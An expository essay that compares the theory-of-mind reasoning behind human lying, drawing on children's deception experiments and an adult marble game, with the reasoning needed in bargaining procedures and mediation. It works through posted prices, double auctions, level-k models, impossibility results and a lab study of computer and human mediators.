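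A sender who always lies will lose to any receiver who notices and picks the other box. In equilibrium, the sender tells the truth half the time, at random. Children aged seven and over played much like adults, mostly lying but occasionally telling the truth to keep the receiver uncertain. With experience, children's play moved towards the equilibrium.

In the other game, two players each took between one and five stickers, and the one who took fewer won. If they took the same number, neither kept any. Most children under four took five, which could never win. By seven, children took one or two, as adults did. Sher and colleagues attribute the improvement in both games to more steps of recursive thinking. The sticker game is weak evidence of this, however, because a child could work out from the rules, without considering what the other player is thinking, that a player who takes one sticker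 can't be beaten.

### Self-control and memory

The younger children may have understood what they ought to do but been unable to stop themselves. A three-year-old who wants five stickers has to resist taking five, and a child who knows where the sweet is has to resist pointing at it. Memory might matter too, since a liar must remember both what happened and what she said happened. Sher and colleagues found that children with better working memory were more likely to use sophisticated strategies in the sticker game, and that working memory improved markedly between six and seven, around the age when strategic play appeared.

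The evidence on self-control is mixed. In Talwar and Lee's 2008 study, only one of three tests of executive function (a family of skills that includes self-control and working memory) was related to lying. Across studies, the correlation between executive function and lying is about 0.13, which is smaller than the correlation between theory of mind and lying. It is larger for keeping up a lie than for telling one. Wang and colleagues measured self-control with forty rounds of Simon Says, in which children must stay still unless an instruction begins with "Simon says". The scores had almost no correlation with lying at any of the three tests (between −0.11 and −0.01), and belief understanding still predicted lying after the researchers controlled for these scores.

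In the forbidden-toy experiment, only children who peek have anything to lie about. Children with strong self-control may not peek, so the experiment may leave out some of the children who would be best at suppressing the truth. This could hide part of the effect of self-control on lying.

Memory is a more serious rival explanation for the second-order results. Second-order stories are longer and more complicated than first-order ones, and Wang and colleagues note that they demand more verbal ability and working memory. Keeping a lie consistent over several questions plausibly requires the same abilities. Children might improve at both between five and eight mainly because they can hold more in mind, even if the lie doesn't require a second-order thought. Self-control and memory are much weaker explanations for why the three-year-olds in the training experiment began to lie, since random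 assignment should have spread those abilities evenly between the groups.

### How adults fit a lie to its hearer

Adults rarely have trouble with a false-belief story, so researchers who study how adults lie test whether they use what they know about other minds. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) had students play a game with a box of red and blue marbles. The sender drew ten marbles at random and reported how many were red. The receiver, who couldn't see the draw, either accepted the report or called it a lie.

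In one version, an accepted report earned the sender a point for each red marble she claimed and the receiver a point for each of the rest. A sender caught lying lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. A receiver who wrongly challenged an honest report paid a penalty of 5, while the sender still collected her points. Suppose that the sender lies by reporting *r* red marbles, and that the chance of a challenge is *c*. Her expected score is

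*r*(1 − *c*) − 5*c*.

If she drew 4 and reports 7, this comes to 7 − 12*c*. She would earn 4 by telling the truth, so if only her own points count, lying is better when the chance of a challenge is below 25%.

A sender who thinks that receivers challenge at random expects the same *c* for every report. Under the formula, the largest *r* is then always best, so she should claim ten red marbles every time she lies, whatever is in the box. Oey and colleagues call this the "0th order" model. A sender who considers what the receiver will find plausible should claim fewer reds when the box is mostly blue.

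The 212 students in the first experiment adjusted their claims to the mix of marbles in the box. When they earned points for red marbles and had drawn five red ones, their false reports averaged about one and a half marbles higher if the box was 80% red than if it was 20% red. They also lied more often when the truth would have earned them little. Receivers were more suspicious of reports that were unlikely given the box, or that benefited the sender.

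This could still have been zero-order if senders were choosing numbers that seemed plausible to themselves. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew which part the receiver could see. The box might be 20% red overall but 80% red in the window. Senders fitted their lies to what the receiver believed, even when they knew that belief was false. Fitting a lie this way takes first-order attribution, so the task amounts to a false-belief test.

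It is less clear whether these adults went further. In the recursive model that Oey and colleagues favour, senders reason about receivers who reason about senders, to varying depths. But the rival models left out the receiver's beliefs, so a model in which senders thought only "She believes most of the marbles are red" would also have beaten them. Adults often struggle with the next order when a game requires it. Flobbe, Verbrugge and colleagues (2008), in *Children's Application of Theory of Mind*, cite an experiment by Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang in which adults were generally good at first-order reasoning in a strategic game, but most made serious errors with second-order reasoning. Some adults surely plan double bluffs, but a person can lie well in the marble game, and probably in most used-car sales, with a good first-order model of what the other side will believe.

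## Can a zone of agreement be found without modelling anyone's mind?

If the car's seller and buyer each wrote their true limit on a slip of paper, anyone who can compare two numbers could see that 60 is less than 80 and that a deal is possible. Comparing the slips takes zero orders of belief attribution, so a clerk or a short program could do it. The trouble is that the parties may not write their true limits, and what they write instead may depend on what each expects the other to write. Economists have studied what happens under different procedures, and four of them show how much of this reasoning the rules can remove and what it costs in missed deals. (A mediator who talks to both sides and chooses what to pass on has a harder job than anyone running these procedures.)

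### Comparing sealed offers

*Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposes settling lawsuits by comparing secret offers. An escrow agent, who could be the clerk of the court, receives a demand from the plaintiff and an offer from the defendant. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, the agent tells neither side anything, not even whether the other made an offer. Online "blind bidding" services make the same comparison by computer. In the car sale, honest offers of 60 and 80 would produce a price of 70.

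The escrow's secrecy spares the parties some thinking about each other's beliefs, because the other side never sees an offer that fails. If the buyer openly offers 75, the seller learns that his limit is at least 75 and can hold out for more. A buyer who keeps quiet for this reason is thinking, "She'll believe my limit is at least 75", which is a second-order belief. Lawyers have the same worry, and often resist suggesting a settlement first in case it makes them look weak.

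The escrow still reveals some information. A defendant who submits a hopelessly low offer learns nothing from the agent's silence, because no plaintiff would have accepted it. But a defendant who makes a serious offer and hears nothing can conclude that the plaintiff's case is probably strong. A plaintiff with a weak case therefore has some reason to hold back and give the same impression. So Miller and Gertner claim only that the escrow reduces the problem.

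They expect the problem to be worse in lawsuits than in ordinary sales. Both sides of a lawsuit value the same thing, the likely result at trial, so a sign that the plaintiff expects little also lowers what the defendant will pay. A car buyer who learns that the seller would take 60 may offer less, but the car is usually still worth 80 to him.

Keeping the offers secret doesn't make them honest, either. If the buyer writes 80, the seller gets 70 by writing 60 and 79 by writing 78. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and how much she can safely exaggerate depends on what he will write.

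One way to discourage exaggeration is to leave open who will be the buyer. Brams and Mitts (2014), in *Law and Mechanism Design*, describe a procedure called Fair Buy-Sell, offered online by Fair Outcomes, a firm whose advisory board Brams chairs. Two co-owners each name a price for a share, and the one who names more buys the other out at the average of the two prices. If they name 40 and 30, the buyer pays 35, and both do better than they offered. Someone who names more than the share is worth to them may overpay, and someone who names less may have to sell for too little. According to Brams and Mitts, co-owners with equal shares therefore have an incentive to be honest. This doesn't help in the car sale, where everybody knows who owns the car.

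### A posted price

Suppose a mediator takes a price of 70 from a used-car guide and asks each party privately to say yes or no to it. The sale goes ahead only if both say yes. The seller, who would accept as little as 60, should say yes, and so should the buyer, who would pay up to 80. Answering truthfully is best for each party whatever the other says, which makes it what game theorists call a *dominant* strategy. Neither party therefore needs to think about the other.

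An agreement can therefore be found with zero orders of belief attribution, which is also the minimum for a lie. The mediator, like the parties, doesn't need to attribute beliefs to anyone, because she can choose the price from records of past sales.

The mediator may choose a price that fails even though a deal is possible, such as 50 or 85. She can't safely fix this by trying another price after a refusal. A buyer who expects another price might refuse 70 in the hope of being offered 65, and his answer would again depend on what he thought the seller would accept.

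Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, proved that posted prices are essentially the only procedures that give both a buyer and a seller a dominant strategy. The result applies to procedures in which trade is voluntary and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Gerstgrasser, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-unit Bilateral Trade*, give a short version of the reasoning:

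1. If the price depended on what the buyer reported, he could sometimes lower it by lying, so it can't depend on his report.
2. By the same argument, what the seller receives can't depend on her report.
3. The buyer's payment is the seller's receipt, so neither report can affect it, and somebody must have fixed the price in advance.

The mediator may still choose the price at random, as long as the parties' answers don't affect it.

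A sensible fixed price can do reasonably well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof that setting the price at the median of sellers' limits, which half of sellers would accept, secures on average at least half of the highest possible total value, whatever the distribution of limits. This total includes the value of the car to a seller who keeps it.

Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found that a procedure can produce larger expected gains than any posted price if it drops the condition that all of the buyer's money goes to the seller.

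For a single car at a fixed price, a procedure in which neither side gains by lying can make every sale that both parties want at that price. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that no such procedure can guarantee this when there are several units or several kinds of goods. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) finds that posted prices are still the only choice if both sides must have dominant strategies and the procedure must work without randomness.

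### A price cap

Börgers and Li discuss a procedure that lets the seller use what she knows about the buyer. The mediator sets a maximum price, say 85. The seller either refuses to trade or names a price no higher than the cap, which the buyer accepts or rejects. If the buyer will pay at most about 80, a posted price of 85 would prevent a sale, but with a cap of 85, a seller who thinks the buyer's limit is about 80 can ask for 75.

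The buyer still needs zero orders, because he only has to compare 75 with 80. The seller needs one, because she has to estimate his limit. She must also expect him to accept any price below it, but she doesn't need to consider what he believes about her, because that can't change his answer.

Börgers and Li call a procedure "strategically simple" if each party can find a best strategy using only a belief about the other's preferences and certainty that the other is rational. A party is rational in this sense if it never picks a strategy when another would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A belief about someone's preferences is a first-order attribution, so a strategically simple procedure never requires more than one order of attribution.

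In every strategically simple procedure for a single buyer and seller who can each refuse to trade, one party either proposes a price from a permitted list or refuses to trade, and the other accepts or rejects that price. A posted price is the special case in which the list has only one price.

To see why so little survives, suppose that both parties' messages could affect the price. The seller's best message would then depend on which message the buyer sent. She couldn't predict his message from his limit alone, because a rational buyer with a limit of 80 might send any of several messages, depending on what he believed about her. To avoid this, the rules must ensure that once we know both parties' preferences and rule out irrational choices, one party alone decides the outcome. Börgers and Li call that party a "local dictator". Under the price cap it is the seller, because once we know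 that the buyer's limit is 80, her price determines whether they trade.

No strategically simple procedure can always choose the outcome with the highest total gain. Simple procedures also aren't always obvious, since people in experiments often fail to notice that they have a dominant strategy. Börgers and Li argue that whoever runs a simple procedure can at least explain the reasoning persuasively to participants.

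### The double auction

The double auction uses the same rule as the escrow. The parties submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Economists usually analyse it as a single chance to trade, with no bargaining before or after.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out what fully rational parties would do in 1983. Suppose that each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and that neither limit gives any clue to the other. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with limit *v* and a seller with limit *c* offer

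bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12,  ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

Buyers with limits below 1/4 and sellers with limits above 3/4 have no chance of trading, so it doesn't matter what they offer. The bid reaches the ask only if *v* is at least *c* + 1/4, so on a scale of 0 to 100, the buyer's limit must be at least 25 above the seller's. Our buyer, with a limit of 80, bids 61.7, and our seller, with a limit of 60, asks for 65. Each has shaded their offer to get a better price, so they miss a deal worth 20.

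The equilibrium offers assume endless reasoning, since each party's best offer depends on a forecast of the other's. A level-k model adds the layers of reasoning one at a time. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, assumes that a level-1 buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to ask for anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer's limit is *v* and he bids *b*, his expected gain is *vb* − 3*b*²/4, so his best bid is 2*v*/3. On a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer with a limit of 80 bids 53.3. By the same reasoning, a level-1 seller with a limit of 60 asks for 73.3.

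A level-2 buyer expects to face level-1 sellers, who never ask for less than 33.3, so he raises his bid to 64.4. If we continue the calculation, a level-3 buyer bids 60.7 and a level-4 buyer 62.0, and the bids converge to 61.7. Each extra level changes the bid by a third as much as the one before. Layers of belief beyond the first few therefore hardly affect the price here, though in principle every layer matters, as Börgers and Li say.

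The next table compares the procedures when limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The expected gain is the average over all pairs of buyers and sellers, counting pairs that don't trade as zero.

| Procedure | Orders the parties need | Chance of a sale | Expected gain | Our car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, if both were honest | 0 | 50% | 16.7 | Sold at 70 |
| Double auction, equilibrium | No limit | 28% | 14.1 | Not sold |
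| Double auction, two level-1 parties | About 0 | 12.5% | 8.3 | Not sold |
| Double auction, two level-2 parties | About 1 | 35% | About 15 | Sold at 63.3 |
| Posted price of 50 | 0 | 25% | 12.5 | Not sold |
| Price cap of 75 | Seller 1, buyer 0 | 25% | 12.5 | Sold at 75 |

On a scale of 0 to 1, the expected gain is 1/6 if every worthwhile sale happens, 9/64 in the equilibrium of the double auction, and 1/8 at a posted price of 1/2. (For two level-1 parties it is 1/12. Crawford prints 1/24, apparently by mistake, since such pairs trade one time in eight and gain 2/3 on average when they do.)

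With prices in hundreds of dollars, equilibrium bidders gain an average of $1,406 per pair, while parties who answer yes or no to the best posted price gain $1,250. The $156 difference is a rough estimate of what parties lose by doing without any model of the other side. They lose more by keeping their limits private, since even equilibrium bidders fall $260 short of the $1,667 they would gain if every worthwhile sale happened.

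The double auction is a bad choice for people who can't reason well about each other. Two level-1 parties gain only $833, because each asks for too much without expecting the other to do the same. But deeper reasoning doesn't always help. Level-2 parties do better than equilibrium bidders, and sell our car, because each overestimates how greedy the other will be and so makes a more generous offer.

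The mediator needs to know less to set a price cap than to post a price, although the cap appears to do no better in the table. The seller's first-order reasoning about the buyer makes up for what the mediator doesn't know. A seller who knows that buyers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 does best to ask for the price halfway between her own limit and 100, or the cap if that is lower. The expected gain is then 12.5 for every cap from 50 to 100. With a posted price, it falls to 9.4 if the mediator chooses 75 instead of 50.

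### Why some good deals must fail

We might hope that a cleverer procedure would find every deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller with independent private limits drawn from overlapping ranges. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and never when it is below.
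- Each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The proof starts by replacing any procedure with one in which the parties confidentially report their limits and the rules make the offers they would have made in equilibrium. If a party could gain by lying in the new procedure, it could have gained by making a different offer in the old one. So it is enough to show that no procedure in which the parties report honestly in equilibrium can find every deal.

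Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, illustrates why honesty costs too much with a seller whose limit is 2 or 6 and a buyer whose limit is 3 or 7, all equally likely. They should trade unless the seller's limit is 6 and the buyer's is 3. When they trade, the price can be at most 3 if the buyer's limit is 3, and must be at least 6 if the seller's limit is 6. Setting these prices at exactly 3 and 6 gives a buyer with a limit of 7 and a seller with a limit of 2 the least reason to lie. The only price left to choose is *p*, the price when the limits are 7 and 2.

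A buyer with a limit of 7 who reports it honestly pays *p* half the time and 6 the other half, for an average gain of (7 − *p*)/2 + 1/2. If he claims that his limit is 3, he pays 3 half the time and fails to trade the other half, for an average gain of 2. He will be honest only if *p* is at most 4. A seller with a limit of 2 is tempted to claim that her limit is 6, and she will be honest only if *p* is at least 5, so no price makes both of them honest.

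If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every worthwhile sale happens, a buyer with limit *v* trades with probability *v*. When his limit rises slightly, his expected gain must rise by at least *v* times the increase, because he could still report the old limit. Adding up these increases from zero gives him an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. Sellers also need an average of 1/6, so honest reporting requires average gains of 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6, leaving a shortfall of 1/6.

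An outsider could make honesty a dominant strategy by charging the buyer the seller's reported limit of 60, paying the seller the buyer's reported limit of 80, and covering the difference of 20 herself. Each party's report would then affect only whether they trade, not the price that party pays or receives. The procedures that Brams and Mitts recommend for settlement talks include one that rewards the parties with a bonus.

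Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when limits are spread evenly, no procedure without a subsidy can beat the double auction's 9/64. Even people who could follow every layer of belief would therefore miss some good deals as long as their limits stayed private, so failing to sell our car doesn't show that the parties or the mediator reasoned too little about each other.

### Putting the reasoning into the rules

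The same theory suggests one way to help shallow reasoners. In an honest version of the double auction, the parties report their limits and trade only if the reports are at least 25 apart, at a price of (*v* + *c*)/3 + 16.7. If everyone is honest, this gives the same results as the equilibrium of the double auction. Crawford shows that when limits are spread evenly, parties at level 1 or any higher level will be honest. A level-1 party expects the other's report to be spread evenly too, and honest reports are. Two level-1 parties can therefore gain the full $1,406 instead of $833, because the rules already include the shading.

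Honesty isn't a dominant strategy here. If the seller knew the buyer's limit was 80, she would do better to report 55 than 60, because 55 would produce a sale at 61.7. She reports 60 only because she doesn't know the buyer's limit.

Crawford also considers a double auction that bans asks below 25 and bids above 75. If level-1 parties use the permitted range to predict what the other will offer, they make exactly the equilibrium offers. He knows of no evidence that people would think this way, although he notes that similar effects are common in marketing.

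### What if nobody knows how deeply the parties reason?

Two results about level-k parties are both correct but seem to contradict each other because they allow different procedures. Crawford (2021) concludes that if the designer can't observe the parties' levels, generally only posted prices work. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland 2022), the published version of the paper with the two-value example, concludes that level-k parties can make every worthwhile trade.

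In Crawford's model, the parties report only their limits, and the procedure must make honesty the best choice at every level. He assumes that some parties are at level 1 and others are higher. Level-1 parties think all reports are equally likely. Higher-level parties expect honest reports, so they think reports follow the true distribution of limits. If the price or the chance of a sale varied with the reports, the two groups would disagree about whether a given lie was worth telling. A fixed price avoids this problem because the best report no longer depends on anyone's beliefs. The evenly spread limits above are a special case in which the two groups agree.

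This is another argument for posted prices. Crawford shows why a designer who can't predict how people will reason would need dominant strategies, which Hagerty and Rogerson required from the start.

Kneeland's parties can send messages that also reveal their level. In the two-value example, each party picks one of four messages. The table shows the price for each combination when the parties are at level 1 or level 2.

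| Buyer's button | Seller: blank | Seller: "2, level 1" | Seller: "2, level 2" | Seller: "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | No sale |
| "7, level 1" | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| "7, level 2" | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| "3" | No sale | 3 | 3 | No sale |

A level-2 buyer with a limit of 7 expects a level-1 seller, who will press "2, level 1" or "6". If the buyer presses his own button, he expects to pay 3 or 6, for an average gain of 2.5. Pretending that his limit is 3 would give him an average gain of only 2, so he is honest. A level-2 seller with a limit of 2 expects a price of 6 or 3 and is honest for the same reason.

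When these two meet, they trade at 4.5, although the buyer was hoping for 3 and the seller for 6. In the original problem, the buyer needed a price of at most 4 and the seller needed at least 5. The table satisfies both because they expect different prices for the same sale, and at least one of them must be wrong. The blank buttons have a similar effect on level-1 parties, who think every button is equally likely to be pressed. A level-1 buyer believes he has a one in four chance of paying only 2, but no seller at level 1 or 2 ever presses the blank button.

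The table also sets different prices for people with the same limits. A level-2 buyer with a limit of 7 pays a level-1 seller 3, while a level-1 buyer with the same limit pays a level-2 seller 6, even if both sellers have a limit of 2. Kneeland shows that this flexibility is essential. If the rules had to set a single outcome for each pair of limits, level-k parties would face the same incentive conditions as equilibrium parties, and the impossibility result would apply again.

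Kneeland's result holds under a range of beliefs. The same table works whatever level-2 parties believe about how common each limit is, and a slightly different one works if they think some of the people they meet are at level 0. But the table would fail with a level-3 buyer. He expects level-2 sellers, so pressing "7, level 2" would give him an average gain of 1.75, and he would do better to claim that his limit is 3. He would then miss the sale whenever the seller's limit was 6. The general theorem covers any finite number of levels, but the designer has to build the procedure around the highest one.

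Repeated use could also undermine the procedure, because the parties may learn what others really do, and correct beliefs would bring back the original impossibility. A clerk could run Kneeland's table without attributing a belief to anyone, but its designer has to know a lot about how the parties misjudge each other. A posted price works without that knowledge, but the parties miss some deals.

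## What must a mediator who talks to both sides keep track of?

Most human mediators do more than compare sealed offers. They meet each party privately, ask questions, and decide what to tell the other side. These private meetings provide the strongest argument that mediation needs more orders of belief attribution than lying, because what each party says in them depends partly on what it thinks about the other.

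### Two private meetings

Suppose the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay as much as 80, but she tells the mediator that she can't take less than 72, and he then says that he can't go above 70. A mediator who believed them both would wrongly conclude that no deal was possible and end the talks.

The mediator's thought about the seller, "Her limit is about 60," is first-order. But to get to 60 from her stated 72, the mediator has to judge how much she exaggerated. She may have named a high figure because she expects the buyer to pay a lot, and recognizing this takes a second-order thought, such as "She thinks his limit is 85." The buyer may have said 70 because he expects the seller to believe it, and recognizing that takes a third-order thought, such as "He thinks she believes his limit is 70."

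Next, the mediator considers suggesting a price of 70 to the buyer. The buyer may take this as a sign that the seller would accept 70, and hold out for 65. The mediator's thought "He'll believe her limit is 70 or less" is second-order. The buyer knows the mediator has just come from the seller's room, so he may treat anything the mediator says as a hint about what she said there. "He believes I know her limit" is third-order. The seller may foresee this and keep her limit to herself. If the mediator works out why, he might think, "She's afraid he'll believe I know her limit", which is fourth-order.

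| The mediator's thought | Order | A habit that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| "Her limit is about 60" | 1 | Look up what similar cars sold for |
| "She said 72 because she thinks his limit is 85" | 2 | Take a sixth off every seller's figure |
| "If I suggest 70, he'll believe her limit is 70 or less" | 2 | Put the same price to both and say that it comes from a price guide |
| "He believes I know her limit" | 3 | Choose the price before asking either of them for a limit |
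| "She's afraid he'll believe I know her limit" | 4 | Promise both never to pass on a limit |

The last two rows include everything a mediator might think, while the counts for the lies (one order for the lie about the crash, two for the lie about a limit) are close to the minimum. The rows therefore support the hypothesis less than they seem to. A liar's plan can also reach the third or fourth order when fully spelled out, and a mediator with the habits in the last column may not need to attribute any beliefs.

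The habits can lead to bad proposals. If a seller's limit really is 72, a mediator who takes off a sixth will put it at 60 and may suggest 65, which she will refuse. A mediator who understands why this seller said 72 can do better, so extra orders of belief attribution may improve mediation even where they aren't necessary.

Parties seem to say more in private. In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy report on 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York, where parties were less hostile, gave more information and proposed more new solutions in private meetings than in joint ones. The study was observational, so part of the difference could arise because private meetings tend to happen at a particular stage of a dispute.

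### What the parties learn from silence

John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US labor secretary, described a technique that seems to avoid most of this reasoning. Near the end of a negotiation, each side wants the other to move first, so the mediator puts a package to each side separately. If both accept, the mediator brings them together and tells them that, "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement". If only one accepts, the mediator does not tell the other side about the acceptance.

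In *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, Fanning (2019) tested this technique in a mathematical model and found a flaw. In the model, two parties divide a dollar. Each may be flexible or stubborn, and a stubborn party never accepts less than a fixed share. A party revealed as flexible has to concede, so flexible parties pretend to be stubborn and wait.

In the car sale, suppose the seller is holding out for 75 and the buyer for 65, and the mediator privately suggests 70 to each. If the seller accepts but the mediator announces nothing, the seller concludes that the buyer refused and is probably stubborn, so she becomes more willing to settle for 65. A flexible buyer can foresee this and will refuse 70 in the hope of paying 65. The technique therefore fails even though the mediator has kept every secret.

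To spot the flaw, a mediator would need a third-order thought such as "He expects her to believe that he intends to hold out", but the remedy is simple. Fanning shows that the technique can help if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted, provided that the parties are likely enough to be flexible. A seller who hears nothing can then attribute the silence to the mediator. Real mediators may produce this effect by accident, since messages get lost and people misunderstand each other. A mediator could also produce it on purpose by rolling a die to decide whether to announce a deal, without considering what anyone believes.

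However, Fanning describes an earlier model by Jarque and colleagues in which the technique can work without the die. In that model, some buyers and sellers would never reach a deal by themselves, and the gains from bringing them together can outweigh the damage done by silence.

### Secrets that both sides know

When one person tells another a fact, the listener also learns that the speaker knows it, and the speaker learns that the listener now knows it. Ayres and Nalebuff (1997), in *Common Knowledge As A Barrier To Negotiation*, argue that negotiators often want to pass on a fact without either side learning that the other knows it, especially when stating it could sound like a threat or an insult.

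Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, gives a similar example. A supplier tells a manufacturer that no one else can deliver in time, so the manufacturer must pay the supplier's price or shut down its factory. The supplier's claim may be true, and the manufacturer might have paid if it had simply learned how few alternatives it had. But now the manufacturer also knows that the supplier is ready to exploit its weakness, and the supplier knows that it knows. Each has a reason to trust the other less, and the partnership may break down.

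Ayres and Nalebuff's solution is a mediator who talks to each side alone. The mediator can warn the manufacturer that the supplier may walk away, without repeating the threat. To see why the wording matters, the mediator may need to think, "He'll believe she wants him to be afraid", which is third-order. Koessler adds that a mediator can't always keep the extra layers of belief from getting through. The manufacturer may well guess who was behind the warning.

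In other disputes, the extra layers help bring about a settlement, but they also determine who wins. Koessler works through an example of Ayres and Nalebuff's in which a union goes on strike to win job security, which would be worth $60 to the union and would cost management $100. The strike costs the union $1 a day and management $3 a day. The union has a strike fund of $70 and management has $300. Either side must give in when its money runs out, so the union can last 70 days and management 100.

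Suppose everyone knows all of this except the size of the union's fund. If management learns the figure, it can work out that waiting for the union's money to run out will leave it with $90. Giving in on day 38, after 37 days of strike, would leave it with 300 − 100 − 111 = $89, so from day 38 onwards management does better to wait. If the union knows this, it has no reason to strike beyond day 38, so it gives in then with $33 left.

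If management knows that the union will give in by day 38, it expects to have 300 − 111 = $189 left if it waits. Giving in on day 5 would leave it with $188, so it does better to wait from day 5 onwards. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that the union gives in at once.

| What the parties know | What they do | Order for the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Management knows the size of the fund | Management won't give in from day 38 | 0 |
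| The union knows the line above | The union gives in by day 38 | 1 |
| Management knows the line above | Management won't give in from day 5 | 2 |
| The union knows the line above | The union gives in by day 5 | 3 |
| Management knows the line above | Management won't give in at all | 4 |
| The union knows the line above | The union gives in on day 1 | 5 |

Koessler counts six levels because he includes the reasoner's own knowledge. Suppose a mediator who has learned the size of the union's fund mentions it in front of both sides. All six lines then hold at once, and the strike should end on the first day, to the union's disadvantage. If the mediator instead tells management privately, only the first line holds, and the union may go on striking until its fund is empty.

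Real negotiators probably don't reason through all six lines. Koessler compares the strike to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. In theory, the first player should stop at once, but people in experiments don't. The example is more useful as a warning to mediators that they may have to decide both what to tell people and who should see them being told.

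### Who does the reasoning?

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Roger Myerson (2007) studies a mediator who follows a published plan. In his example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A seller at $0 or a buyer at $100 is "weak", meaning willing to trade at more prices. A seller at $80 or a buyer at $20 is "strong". They should trade unless both are strong.

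Suppose each party privately tells the mediator its value. If the mediator just suggested the price halfway between the two values, the parties would be tempted to exaggerate, as they are with sealed offers. A weak seller who expected the buyer to be honest would gain $30 on average by reporting her true value, but $45 by claiming it is $80.

Myerson's plan removes the temptation by making a claim of strength less profitable:

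- If both parties say they are weak, the mediator suggests a price of $50.
- If only one says so, the mediator suggests a trade five times out of six, at $80 if the seller is the strong one and $20 if the buyer is.
- If both say they are strong, the mediator suggests no trade.

A weak seller now expects $33.33 whether she lies or tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie. Removing that incentive means that one pair in twelve misses a worthwhile trade. The plan also depends on the mediator keeping each side's report from the other. If the seller learned that the buyer had admitted to being weak, she could expect $66.67 by claiming to be strong and $50 by telling the truth.

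The mediator can carry out this plan by rolling a die, without any theory of mind. The plan's designer has to attribute beliefs, but fewer than we might expect. The designer assumes that everyone will be honest and checks whether anyone would gain by lying. The highest-order thought in this check is "She expects him to report his true value", which is second-order. If no one would gain by lying, honesty is a best reply to honesty, so the designer doesn't have to work through an endless series of the parties' guesses about each other.

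In *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2022), the buyer and seller don't fully know what the asset is worth to them, so the mediator can also decide how much each learns about their own value. In the simplest version, the seller learns her value and reports it to the mediator, and the buyer learns only whether his value is higher or lower than hers. Every worthwhile trade then happens, but one party gets all the gain.

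The mediator can make the split of gains fairer without changing the price by going back and forth between the parties, revealing a little information at a time and arranging temporary transfers of ownership. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem, which assumes that the parties know their limits from the start. Gottardi and Mezzetti call their results an upper bound on what a mediator can achieve, because their mediator has unusually free control over what the parties find out.

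*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two countries that may go to war, each of which privately knows whether it is strong or weak. The mediator can't force either country to accept a settlement, but in some conditions can prevent more wars than simple direct talks would, notably when war is very costly or the countries are very uncertain about each other.

A version with numbers shows how this works. Two sides dispute 100 points, and half of all sides are strong. War shrinks the total to 70. A strong side takes all 70 from a weak one, and two equal sides get 35 each. Each side privately reports its strength, and the mediator responds as follows:

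| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong side and 30 to the weak one (five times in eight), or 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each (half the time), or the mediator quits and war follows |

A strong side that is offered 50 would fight for 70 if it knew the other side was weak. But the mediator also offers 50 to pairs of strong sides. If everyone reports honestly, a strong side that is offered 50 has a 4/7 chance of facing a strong opponent and a 3/7 chance of facing a weak one. Fighting would therefore bring it (4/7 × 35) + (3/7 × 70) = 50 points on average, the same as the offer. A weak side has nothing to gain by claiming to be strong, since it expects 43.75 points either way. War breaks out only when two strong sides meet and the mediator quits, which happens in one pair in eight.

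As in Myerson's example, the designer does the reasoning and the mediator only has to follow the plan. Following it can still be hard, because the mediator must sometimes walk away from a dispute that could have been settled. If the parties expected a mediator to relent, weak sides would have more reason to lie.

The result doesn't apply directly to the car sale. Hörner and colleagues explain that the mediator's advantage depends on each country's strength affecting what its opponent can win. In a similar model where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, a mediator does no better than direct talks. The buyer's limit is more like that secret, because it doesn't change what the car is worth to the seller.

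### The plan in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this plan on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, the software paired players at random and told each one privately whether they were strong or weak. In some sessions half the players were strong on average, and in others a third were.

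Every session included three main versions of the game. In one, players sent each other a message about their strength, which could be false or blank, and then demanded a share. In another, they sent the message to a computer that followed the theoretically best plan, and the plan stayed on screen throughout. In the third, another participant acted as mediator and could recommend anything. Players could reject any recommendation, but doing so led to war.

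| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Human mediator | Best case in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 38% | 100% |
| Pairs that made peace | 57% | 55% | 50% | 87.5% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 64% | 49% | 100% |
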